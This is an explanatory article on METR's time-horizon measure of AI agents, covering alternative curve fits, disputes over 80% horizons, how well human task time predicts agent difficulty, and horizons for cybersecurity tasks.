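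Kwa and colleagues tested different amounts of regularization in 2025 and found that the trend hardly changed. Barry explains that the results have become more sensitive to these choices as agents approach the limits of the suite.

### Other reasonable curves

After finding one mistake, Barry checked how much METR's other choices mattered. He tried more than ten alternatives, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest 50% horizon at the time, so its result depended most on the choice of curve.

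One alternative caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task flattens the curve less. Another, the Weibull curve, comes from survival statistics, with failing a task in place of dying. The simplest survival model has a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested the constant-risk model as a default, but changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. In that analysis, the risk falls as a task goes on, so agents do worse than a constant risk would predict on tasks shorter than their horizon and better on longer ones.

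A third alternative gives all agents the same slope. Barry thought it might make sense to pull each agent's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. The more strongly he pulled them, the better the curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, so he used a single shared slope.

The table shows Opus 4.6's horizons before and after Barry's rough correction for errors in the human times. He reports the corrected figures and the percentage changes, from which the approximate uncorrected figures follow:

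| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all agents | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |

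The shared slope reduces the uncorrected 50% horizon by almost a third. After the correction, all four 50% horizons are between about seven and eight hours, so the choice of curve matters much less. Across all his alternatives and the recent models, Barry found that the 50% horizon fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's confidence intervals. Dropping the SWAA tasks or the family weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

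Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and testing how well it predicted the agent's results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both of his measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with more tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They improved the predictions further by replacing the straight line in log human time with a flexible curve, also shared by all agents. Agents' slopes may really differ, but METR's data seem too sparse to measure the differences well.

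With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth in the table. With METR's separate slopes, the fraction for Opus 4.6 is only about a tenth. The shared-slope model predicts better, and it provides no evidence that the newest agents have become less reliable relative to the length of task they can complete, as the smaller fraction could suggest.

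Kwa agrees that a more flexible curve would be better for 80% horizons. He says METR kept the simple one because it is easy to understand, there are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and 80% horizons were originally something of an afterthought. Fitting speed also matters because reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

### Are 80% horizons ten times too long?

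Moss, a LessWrong contributor, argued in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures overstate what agents can do at 80% reliability by roughly an order of magnitude. The argument depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. Under what Moss calls the typical definition, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty. Under the marginal definition, which Moss considers more useful in practice, it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random, so the 80% is an average over easy and hard tasks.

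Suppose that a third of the tasks of some length are typical. Another third are easy, with odds of success eight times as high, and the rest are hard, with odds eight times as low. The table compares a length at which the agent has an 80% chance on typical tasks with one at which it has a 50% chance:

| Typical tasks | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 33% | 70% |
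| 50% | 89% | 11% | 50% |

In the first row, the easy tasks can't raise the average much because the agent's chance of success on them is already close to 100%, while the hard tasks lower it much further. To average 80%, the agent would need shorter tasks. In the second row, the two effects cancel, so the definitions give the same 50% horizon.

The size of the gap depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss estimated this with a version of item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends on its human time plus a random amount. The variation was so large that a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard for agents as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on typical tasks but 0.8 minutes on average, compared with METR's 15 minutes. For the best models at the time, the average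 figure was about six minutes. Moss thought this was rather short but believable, since models often miss part of what the user wants on the first attempt.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the average definition than to the typical one. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every run on every task of that length, easy or hard. The variation among these tasks flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon, so METR doesn't have to estimate the variation separately. Barry agreed, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures success on typical tasks, but suspected that its 80% horizon fit neither definition.

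Kwa also argued that METR's 80% horizons are more likely to be too short. Errors in the human times flatten the curve further, because some tasks labelled as 30 minutes really take much longer. Removing these errors would raise METR's figure to the true average, and also removing the real variation in difficulty would raise it further, to the figure for typical tasks. For the newest model in Moss's original analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, he compared 80% horizons of 110 minutes for typical tasks, 42 minutes from METR and 5 minutes for Moss's average. By his argument, the true average should be between 42 and 110 minutes.

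Barry had built a similar model, also using the average definition, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's 80% horizons were so short because of the tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss included these tasks when measuring how much difficulty varies, so a bad estimate made a task look unusually hard or easy for agents. Barry calculated his horizons only from tasks with measured times. He cautioned that leaving out the other tasks may also have lengthened his horizons, since his 50% horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's too. Korenblit, a data science student, later extended Moss's model to allow for errors in the human times and found that assuming larger errors in the estimates changed little, but did not report 80% horizons.

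One of Barry's alternative curves, local regression, tests this more directly. It estimates the success rate at each length from the results on tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve or a particular variation in difficulty. This is close to measuring the average Moss wanted. For Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes before any correction, almost the same as METR's 1 hour 10 minutes. If METR's method overstated the average tenfold, the two figures should be far apart. The test covers a different model from those in Moss's analysis, but it is strong evidence against an error of that size.

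Moss's distinction still matters to anyone deciding what to delegate, because many of the failures behind an 80% average success rate may come from tasks the agent would probably fail again.

METR does not publish horizons for much higher success rates. The formula can produce a horizon for any rate. For example, the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 would have a 99% horizon of about 76 seconds. But Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in its entire suite. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If broken scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

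## Whether human time predicts what is hard for an agent

METR's method treats two tasks as equally hard for agents if they take people the same time. This is a reasonable approximation across the first suite as a whole. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the average falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises. A straight line fits with an R<sup>2</sup> of about 0.83, so human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks.

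The R<sup>2</sup> of 0.83 somewhat overstates how well human time predicts difficulty, because R<sup>2</sup> depends on how widely the tasks vary in length. Tasks in the first suite range from about a second to 30 hours. Most models solve nearly all the SWAA tasks and hardly any of the eight-hour ones, so these two extremes alone would produce a fairly high R<sup>2</sup>. The variation due to length is 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9 times the variation around the line. If the tasks had half the spread in log time, the variation due to length would be a quarter as large, and R<sup>2</sup> would fall to about 0.55. With a third of the spread, it would be about 0.35. Averaging over many models also raises R<sup>2</sup>, since it evens out their individual strengths and weaknesses.

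### Tasks of the same length

Human time is a much weaker predictor of how hard any particular task is for an agent. GPT-5, for instance, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its two-hour horizon. If these tasks were all equally hard for it, nearly all of them would have given mixed results, because six flips of a fair coin all land the same way only about once in 32 attempts.

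The same pattern appears throughout the results that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They calculated that if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the human time, all of a model's runs at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. A 50% success rate at a given task length is therefore mostly a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

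The models' successes also overlap, but much of the average correlation of 0.73 comes from length, since every model does better on three-second questions than on eight-hour projects. To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated each model's excess success rate on each task:

excess = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

The predicted rate comes from the model's own logistic curve. If the curve predicts 50%, the excess is 0.5 when the model succeeds 75% of the time and −0.5 when it succeeds 25% of the time.

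Kwa and colleagues measured how far each model's results on a task differed from what the task's length predicted, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between models. A task that is harder than its length suggests for one model therefore tends to be harder than expected for others too. The correlation would be close to zero if length captured everything that makes a task hard for models in general. If each model's difference were the sum of a part common to all models and a part of its own, in the same proportions for every model, the common part would account for 38% of the variation. The rest would come from the models' particular strengths and from chance.

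Kwa and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that other features of tasks affect all the models. For example, two of the hardest tasks for their length require the agent to guess a hidden mathematical function when each probe of it is costly. But errors in the human times would also produce a positive correlation. If the baseliners happened to be slow on a task, METR would overstate its length, and every model would appear to do better on it than expected. The correlation doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

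The definition of excess also gives unexpected successes a lot of influence. A model that succeeds 20% of the time where its curve predicts 2% has an excess of 9, while the excess cannot fall below −1. The 0.38 is good evidence that length leaves out something that models have in common, but it is not a precise measure of how much.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that part of what length leaves out is messiness. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that often make real work harder than a benchmark. A task gets one point for each feature it has. Half of the features are:

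| Feature | What gives the task a point |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | Success depends on using something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
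| No way to check | The task provides no means of testing an answer along the way |
| Unstated requirements | A solution could follow the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Missing information | The agent has to find out things it could not be expected to know |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint is responsible for much of the difficulty |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

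On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from task length. By this estimate, a task with a score of 7 has a success rate about 32 points lower than one of the same length with a score of 3. The relationship can't stay linear up to the research paper's score, because success rates can't fall below zero. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

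Longer tasks in the suite tend to be messier, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. Some of the decline in success on longer tasks may therefore come from messiness rather than length. If so, a long but tidy task should be easier for an agent than expected from its human time.

Messiness seems to have made the tasks harder without changing how fast agents improved at them. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. But even the messiest task scored only half the possible points for messiness, so this is weak evidence about work that has most of the features that make tasks messy.

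Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features somewhat adversarially, picking ones that they expected to make tasks harder and that seemed relevant to how models of the time performed. The measured effect may therefore be too large, and messiness may predict performance less well for models released much earlier or later. Agents' weaknesses do change between models. For example, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed runs the researchers sampled, while o1 did so in 2 of 32.

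### The scrambled files

One experiment shows how hard it is to guess which changes will trouble an agent. In an HCAST task, the agent searches nested folders to answer a question such as how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the folders random numbers for names and the files meaningless names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the question and said only that the answer was in one of the files.

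| Version | Baseliners' time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled | 53 minutes | 50% |

Baseliners took more than twice as long on the scrambled version as on the original, but o1 did better on the scrambled version. In the original, o1 often searched the files for the exact words "AR report". The document was called the "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. In the scrambled version, o1 had no name to search for, so it looked through the files more generally and found the right one more often.

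METR's formula instead predicts that success should have fallen from about 60% to 43% as the human time increased, given o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a typical slope of 0.6. The 16-point rise may be partly luck, because the researchers made only about a hundred runs. If they divided these equally between the two versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points. But the search for "AR report" explains why a clue that speeds people up could mislead an agent.

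### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. This assumption could be wrong even if length and difficulty are closely related. Nguyen and Fithian tested it by estimating the shape of the relationship from the results.

They use the version of METR's method in which all agents share a slope, and replace log human time with a latent difficulty θ for each task:

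log-odds of success = α<sub>agent</sub> − β θ<sub>task</sub>

where α depends on the agent's ability. They then relate the difficulty to the task's human time *t*:

θ<sub>task</sub> = *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*) + difference for the family + difference for the task

The function *f* converts human time into expected difficulty. It can be curved but never decreases, so longer tasks are never easier on average. The other two terms account for the type of task and the individual task. A crossword, for example, could be easier than its length suggests because crosswords are generally easy for agents, or because of something about that particular puzzle. Because repeated runs of a task tend to agree, the calculation also keeps a task with many runs from getting too much weight.

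METR's assumption would be correct if *f* were a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that *f* is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do a typical three-minute task is therefore close to doing a typical 30-minute task. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase in the horizon, but it requires a much larger improvement.

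They don't establish why the curve flattens there. One possible reason is that METR's timings included reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which took up much of the baseliners' time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If tasks of this length differ mainly in how long the instructions take to read, human time would be a poor guide to their difficulty for a model, which reads almost instantly.

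Because a flexible curve can always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, Nguyen and Fithian tested how well it predicted new results. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The full method and a simpler one, which has the flexible curve but no separate difficulty for each task, both did better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

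The measures combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two rules assess the predicted probabilities, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 when an agent fails a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 when it succeeds at a longer one. Setting the horizon too long leads to too many 0.8 penalties, and setting it too short leads to too many 0.2 penalties.

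Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including some whose new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was within the margin of error. For the strongest models, the flexible curves nearly match the straight line. The flat stretch therefore mainly affects how to interpret progress in the GPT-4 era.

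### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian use the flat stretch to distinguish two properties a good scale should have. Human time is *predictive* if it indicates which tasks agents will find hard. It is *comparable* if multiplying the horizon by a given factor means the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the difficulty of a typical task is 0 at three minutes, 0.4 at 30 minutes and 2.4 at five hours, and an agent's log-odds of success are its ability minus the difficulty. Three agents with horizons of those lengths would have these success rates:

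| Length of task | Agent with 3-minute horizon | Agent with 30-minute horizon | Agent with 5-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 8% | 12% | 50% |

The first two agents are almost equally capable, although one has ten times the horizon of the other. Human time does not predict difficulty very well between three and 30 minutes, because each agent does nearly as well on the longer tasks in that range as on the shorter ones. The next tenfold increase in horizon represents five times as much improvement in ability, so equal proportional increases in horizon do not represent equal gains in ability.

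To check for these problems, Nguyen and Fithian plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. They consider human time predictive where the curve *f* is at least as steep as a reference line, along which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. On METR's suite, the curve is steep enough overall, but not for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

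A second chart shows how the chance of success at each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, changed from one AI model to the next. With METR's straight line, the spacing between the seven curves depends only on the chosen lengths. With the flexible curve, the four-minute and 15-minute curves lie close together, meaning that a model that could do four-minute tasks half the time was nearly as good at 15-minute ones.

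Both properties are part of a checklist that Nguyen and Fithian propose for construct validity, which is whether a number measures what people take it to measure:

1. Are the tasks representative enough of real work that solving them shows the capability of interest?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each agent's ability enough to describe the results?
3. Does human time have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and relevant to the capability, and is it well measured?
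4. Does human time predict which tasks are hard for agents?
5. Does the relationship between human time and difficulty stay the same along the scale, and if not, can it be corrected for?

They test only the last two questions and assume that the answer to each of the first three is yes. Those are large assumptions for a mixed suite. METR measures human time differently in HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, which is relevant to the third question. On the second, a single number for ability cannot represent an agent that is strong in machine learning and weak in security. Claude Opus 4.6's large gain on four of the RE-Bench tasks suggests that agents can improve very unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also treats all fields alike, since the only task features it uses are human time and family.

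### Ability in place of minutes

The formula already estimates each agent's ability, so one can plot ability instead of a time horizon. Ability has no natural unit, so Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched their estimates to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The two sets of figures were almost identical, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.996. METR's horizons agreed more closely with these ability estimates than with the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved curve.

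An agent's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, from two-second questions to day-long projects. The flat stretch affects only part of that range, so assuming a straight line barely changes which agents seem more capable or by how much. But it does change how ability converts into minutes, so an estimate that METR's line converts into ten minutes may correspond to a quite different task length on the flexible curve.

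METR's plot may therefore measure general ability on its suite better than it measures the length of task an agent can do half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relationship really bends, the plotted figure is still a useful measure of ability but should not be called a time horizon. The close match may also not hold for longer tasks, since the suite has none over 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again beyond a day's work, or rise more steeply.

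### Inferring human time from the models' results

*BRIDGE*, which infers human times from models' results, uses tasks from five sources: METR's first suite, SWE-bench Verified, 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, the occupational tasks in GDPval, and the hacking challenges in Cybench. It fits a straight line between latent difficulty and log human time on METR's tasks, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

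This R<sup>2</sup> is close to Kwa and colleagues' 0.83 but does not independently confirm it, because both figures come from the same 170 tasks and human times, and mostly from the same models' results. The estimates for the other benchmarks are a stronger test. On SWE-bench Verified, they match the annotators' time bands more closely than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from problem descriptions.

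On Cybench, *BRIDGE* compares its time estimates with how long the first team took to solve each challenge in the original competition. The R<sup>2</sup> is only 0.45, but 92.3% of the estimates are between half and double the real time. This is encouraging for a mixed suite because the scale is based mostly on METR's software tasks, yet it gives sensible times for security work. However, the test leaves out every challenge that no model solved, because universal failure doesn't show how far a task is beyond the models' abilities. Human time is most likely to be misleading on those challenges. Only GPT-4o had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench, so the connection between the two depends largely on models that attempted both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and on six models that attempted both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks.

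The flat stretch is a problem for this method too. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for models, we can't tell from a new task's difficulty whether it would take a person 2 minutes or 30. *BRIDGE* estimates that problems in SWE-bench Verified typically take 4 to 15 minutes, which is within that range.

The straight-line relationship between ability and the logarithm of human time also has less independent support than it appears to. *BRIDGE* argues that if capability grows exponentially, ability rises by a constant amount each year. METR found that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises by a constant amount each year, so ability and log human time should be proportional. Because this argument relies on METR's trend, it weakens *BRIDGE*'s claim that its doubling time of about six months independently validates that trend. The straight line fits METR's data well,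 but Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows that a line can fit well overall and still miss a bend.

### Where human time predicts less

Human time is a weaker guide in some other kinds of work. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested agents on 108 long tasks on a graphical desktop, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from email, a bank website and an earlier report. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. They divided the tasks into three levels of difficulty for people, according to estimated human time, and three levels for agents, according to the average partial score of five AI models:

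| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were more often hard for agents, but only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for them. *OSWORLD 2.0* contrasts this with Kwa and colleagues' results and concludes that time horizons measured on software tasks apply only partly to desktop work.

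The low figure partly reflects a strict definition of "easy". A task counts as easy for agents if the average partial score is above 70%, but even Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent in the main tests, averaged only 54.8% across all the tasks. Few tasks of any length could have met that standard. Human time still clearly affected how many tasks agents completed in full. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and none over about two hours and 40 minutes. Much of the difference from METR's suite may therefore arise because desktop tasks of every length are harder for agents, which shortens the agents' time horizons.

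Some short tasks are hard for agents for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the agent has to close an advertisement that moves around the screen. A person can do this easily, but by the time the agent has looked at a screenshot and chosen where to click, the advertisement has moved. In others, the agent has to check an edited video or notice a message that arrives while it is working. Agents took more steps on longer tasks, so human time predicted how much work they did better than it predicted whether they succeeded.

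Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much broader range of work. Experienced workers provided more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the O\*NET database. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human time predicted success on these tasks poorly.

The overall success rates also differ greatly from METR's. Mertens and colleagues report that in the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people around an hour and a half. On METR's suite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, had a 50% horizon of 18 minutes. The two studies used different tasks and also judged success differently, since Mertens and colleagues relied on workers' judgments and METR on automatic scoring.

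By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on such tasks had risen above 70%. Mertens and colleagues describe this kind of progress as a rising tide, in which models improve gradually on many tasks at once. They contrast it with a crashing wave, in which a narrow group of tasks suddenly becomes possible. A weak relationship between human time and success is consistent with a rising tide. In METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 65%. With a slope of 0.2, the rate rises only to 55%, but it rises almost as much on tasks far shorter or longer than the old horizon.

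These studies suggest several reasons why software tasks fit METR's scale better. At a command line, an agent reads text and types commands, so it seldom fails because something moved on the screen. Its success depends largely on how many decisions it has to get right, which also affects how long a person needs. In office work, human time may often reflect time spent reading and typing, which models do quickly. A routine ten-page report can take someone longer than a one-page analysis that requires much more thought.

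Part of the advantage also comes from how METR builds its suite. It mostly leaves out tasks that require vision or prior knowledge of a project, and its SWAA questions extend the range of task lengths down to a few seconds. A suite made up mainly of tasks that take people between 30 minutes and three hours would probably show a much weaker relationship, even if it contained only software tasks.

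## Comparing software, cybersecurity and machine-learning research

METR reports one horizon for three fields, so an agent that is strong in one field and weak in another gets a figure somewhere in between. Suppose an agent solves 80% of two-hour software tasks but only 20% of two-hour security tasks. If a suite has equal numbers of both, the agent solves half of the two-hour tasks and has a horizon of two hours. If software makes up three-quarters of the suite, the agent solves

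0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

of the two-hour tasks, and its horizon is longer, though nothing about the agent has changed.

METR's formula shows how much longer. With a typical slope of 0.6 in both fields, this agent has a horizon of about ten hours in software and 24 minutes in security. The length at which it succeeds half the time across both fields depends heavily on the mix:

| Software's share of the tasks | Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
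|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 46 minutes |
| Half | 50% | 2 hours |
| Three quarters | 65% | 5 hours 15 minutes |

With an even mix of software and security tasks, the combined horizon is the geometric mean of the software and security horizons. If the software horizon quadruples while the security horizon stays at 24 minutes, the combined horizon doubles. Someone using the combined horizon to track AI's hacking ability could mistake this growth for progress in hacking, even though only the software horizon grew.

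### Where field and length overlap

METR would need tasks of every length in every field to separate the effects of field and length. Its suite lacks this range among the shortest and longest tasks. Every task that takes under a minute comes from SWAA, and every RE-Bench task has a human time of eight hours. An agent that fails at RE-Bench might be bad at long tasks or bad at machine-learning research, and the first suite has only seven other tasks of eight hours or more that could help distinguish between these explanations.

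Kwa and colleagues tested two models whose results differ far more on one collection than on the other. The last column below is the success rate on eight-hour tasks that METR's formula gives for each model's horizon, again with a slope of 0.6:

| Model | 50% horizon | Success on HCAST | Success on RE-Bench | Predicted for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | 58% | 4% | 14% |
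| o3 | 110 minutes | 65% | 40% | 22% |

o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only seven percentage points apart on HCAST, but o3 succeeds ten times as often on RE-Bench. o3 does almost twice as well there as expected from its horizon, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet does much worse than expected. Seven tasks are too few to establish that o3 is particularly strong at machine-learning research, especially since the pass marks mean a small difference in score can separate a success from a failure. But Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 later showed a similar gap on four of the same tasks, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

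The overlap alone does not explain the effect of length. One reader reran METR's regression of average success on human time using only the HCAST tasks. Each doubling of human time lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, versus 7.2 on the whole suite. The fit was much looser (R<sup>2</sup> of 0.48 instead of 0.83), as expected with a narrower range of lengths. Longer tasks are therefore harder even within one collection, although HCAST also mixes fields, and its long tasks may come from different fields than its short ones.

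Comparing the fields properly would require a separate curve for each. Dividing the first suite's 97 HCAST tasks evenly among three fields and five ranges of task length would leave six or seven tasks in each group, some from the same family. Kwa says in his January note for METR that the researchers did only as much work as a sound main result required, because writing tasks and timing people are so expensive. He acknowledges that there are too few data for some analyses of subsets.

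### Can a developer game the horizon?

In 2025 the horizons of the best models rose through the one-to-four-hour range. One critic counted only 14 tasks of that length in the first suite, and argued that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it in a single field. METR has published a short description of every HCAST task, and most of the tasks in this range are security contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could therefore generate similar exercises, or buy them from a data company, without seeing METR's versions.

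A rough calculation shows how far this could go. The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, so it has about seven tasks per doubling. If the slope stays fixed, all tasks have equal weight and their lengths are evenly spread, METR's method moves the horizon until the expected number of successes matches the actual number. Solving *k* more tasks then multiplies the horizon by

2<sup>*k*/7</sup>

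Solving three more tasks raises an agent's time horizon by about 35%, and solving seven more doubles it. A 35% gain is hardly visible on a graph that runs from two seconds to several hours, but it can easily change which company appears to be ahead.

In the critic's view, the horizon rises quickly partly because METR tests what developers are already working on. Developers have commercial reasons to improve at both kinds of work, and OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at them. The critic did not accuse developers of training for METR's graph.

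Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were security contests, and the critic also suspected that the model failed because Anthropic had been wary of training it to hack. The results are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. METR's formula predicts a success rate of about 29% on tasks of that length, so a model with no weakness in security would fail all six about 13% of the time if the tasks were unrelated, and more often if they were similar.

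METR's defenders mostly answered a different part of the critique, the suggestion that an exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting logistic curves. A METR researcher replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Another reader pointed out that the trend also depends on when models solve additional tasks, which the choice of curve doesn't determine. These are good replies about the long-run trend, but they don't address the shortage of tasks. Kwa conceded in January that METR lacked tasks longer than two hours. The enlarged suite has more of them, but leaving out the public tasks still lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because of RE-Bench, so one field can still change the headline figure substantially.

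### What an hour means in each field

Human time is measured differently in each field. HCAST baseliners work towards a target, while RE-Bench baseliners all get a fixed eight hours. METR's security baseliners also have less experience than its software baseliners, and many public security benchmarks don't use paid baseliners at all.

For the hacking challenges in Cybench, the human time is how long the first team took to solve the challenge in the original contest. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) describes one that involves a service that stores keys. The service records each key by setting a pattern of bits. Two published inputs produce the same pattern, so if an attacker enters one of them, the service will accept the other and grant administrator access. The first team took about seven and a half hours to solve it.

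The time the first team took to finish isn't comparable with an HCAST time. That team is the fastest of many, and its members may have divided up the work or been busy with other challenges first. Suppose a typical professional, working alone, would need four times as long. An agent that can do one-hour software tasks and equally demanding security tasks would then have a measured horizon of an hour in software and 15 minutes in security.

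Other contest times instead overstate how long the work takes. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of challenges that involve attacking AI systems, reports that people took an average of 2,440 hours on its slowest challenge. That is more than a year of full-time work at 40 hours a week, so the clock probably kept running when people were not working on the challenge. On an easier challenge, which 82% of people solved, the average was 41.6 hours, and several AI models needed about a minute. No agent solved the 2,440-hour challenge, but three models succeeded in 10% of their attempts at one rated at nearly 1,300 hours. A horizon calculated from these times would be so inflated that it would have little meaning.

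Professional security work often has no natural finishing time either. A company that orders a penetration test, an authorised attack on its own systems, usually buys a week or two of work and gets a list of what the testers find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested professionals and agents on an organisation's live network, with up to ten hours of active work for each person. One agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals and cost much less. Like RE-Bench, this experiment can show who achieves more in a fixed time, but not how long the work takes. It also lacked a real defence, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

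One way around the problem is to measure difficulty in something other than hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also grades security tasks by the expertise they demand, from a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, up to an expert with deep knowledge of the field. On 70 of these tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. Such grades reflect what makes many security tasks hard, but METR's suite has no equivalent, and there is no known way to convert the grades into hours of programming.

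### Time horizons for security alone

In July 2025, Peters made an early attempt to measure a time horizon for security tasks, as a hobby project. He applied METR's method to five combined benchmarks, with tasks ranging from single commands to a contest challenge that took the first team 25 hours. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software. The horizon was doubling about every five months.

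The level is much less trustworthy than the growth rate. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the human times with help from a language model, using Cybench's first-solve times as his main reference points. When a reader objected that these times came from the fastest teams, he agreed that this could explain much of the gap between his results and METR's. He also gave each model only one attempt per task, and at most 15 or 25 actions on the contest challenges.

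In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced in November a larger version of the first study, with a colleague, Jack Payne. They planned to make several attempts at each task and pay a professional for time estimates. They also planned to add two benchmarks built on real software vulnerabilities, because all the long tasks in the first study had come from contests.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, uses Peters's five benchmarks and the two he proposed adding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the study draws on 291 tasks with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

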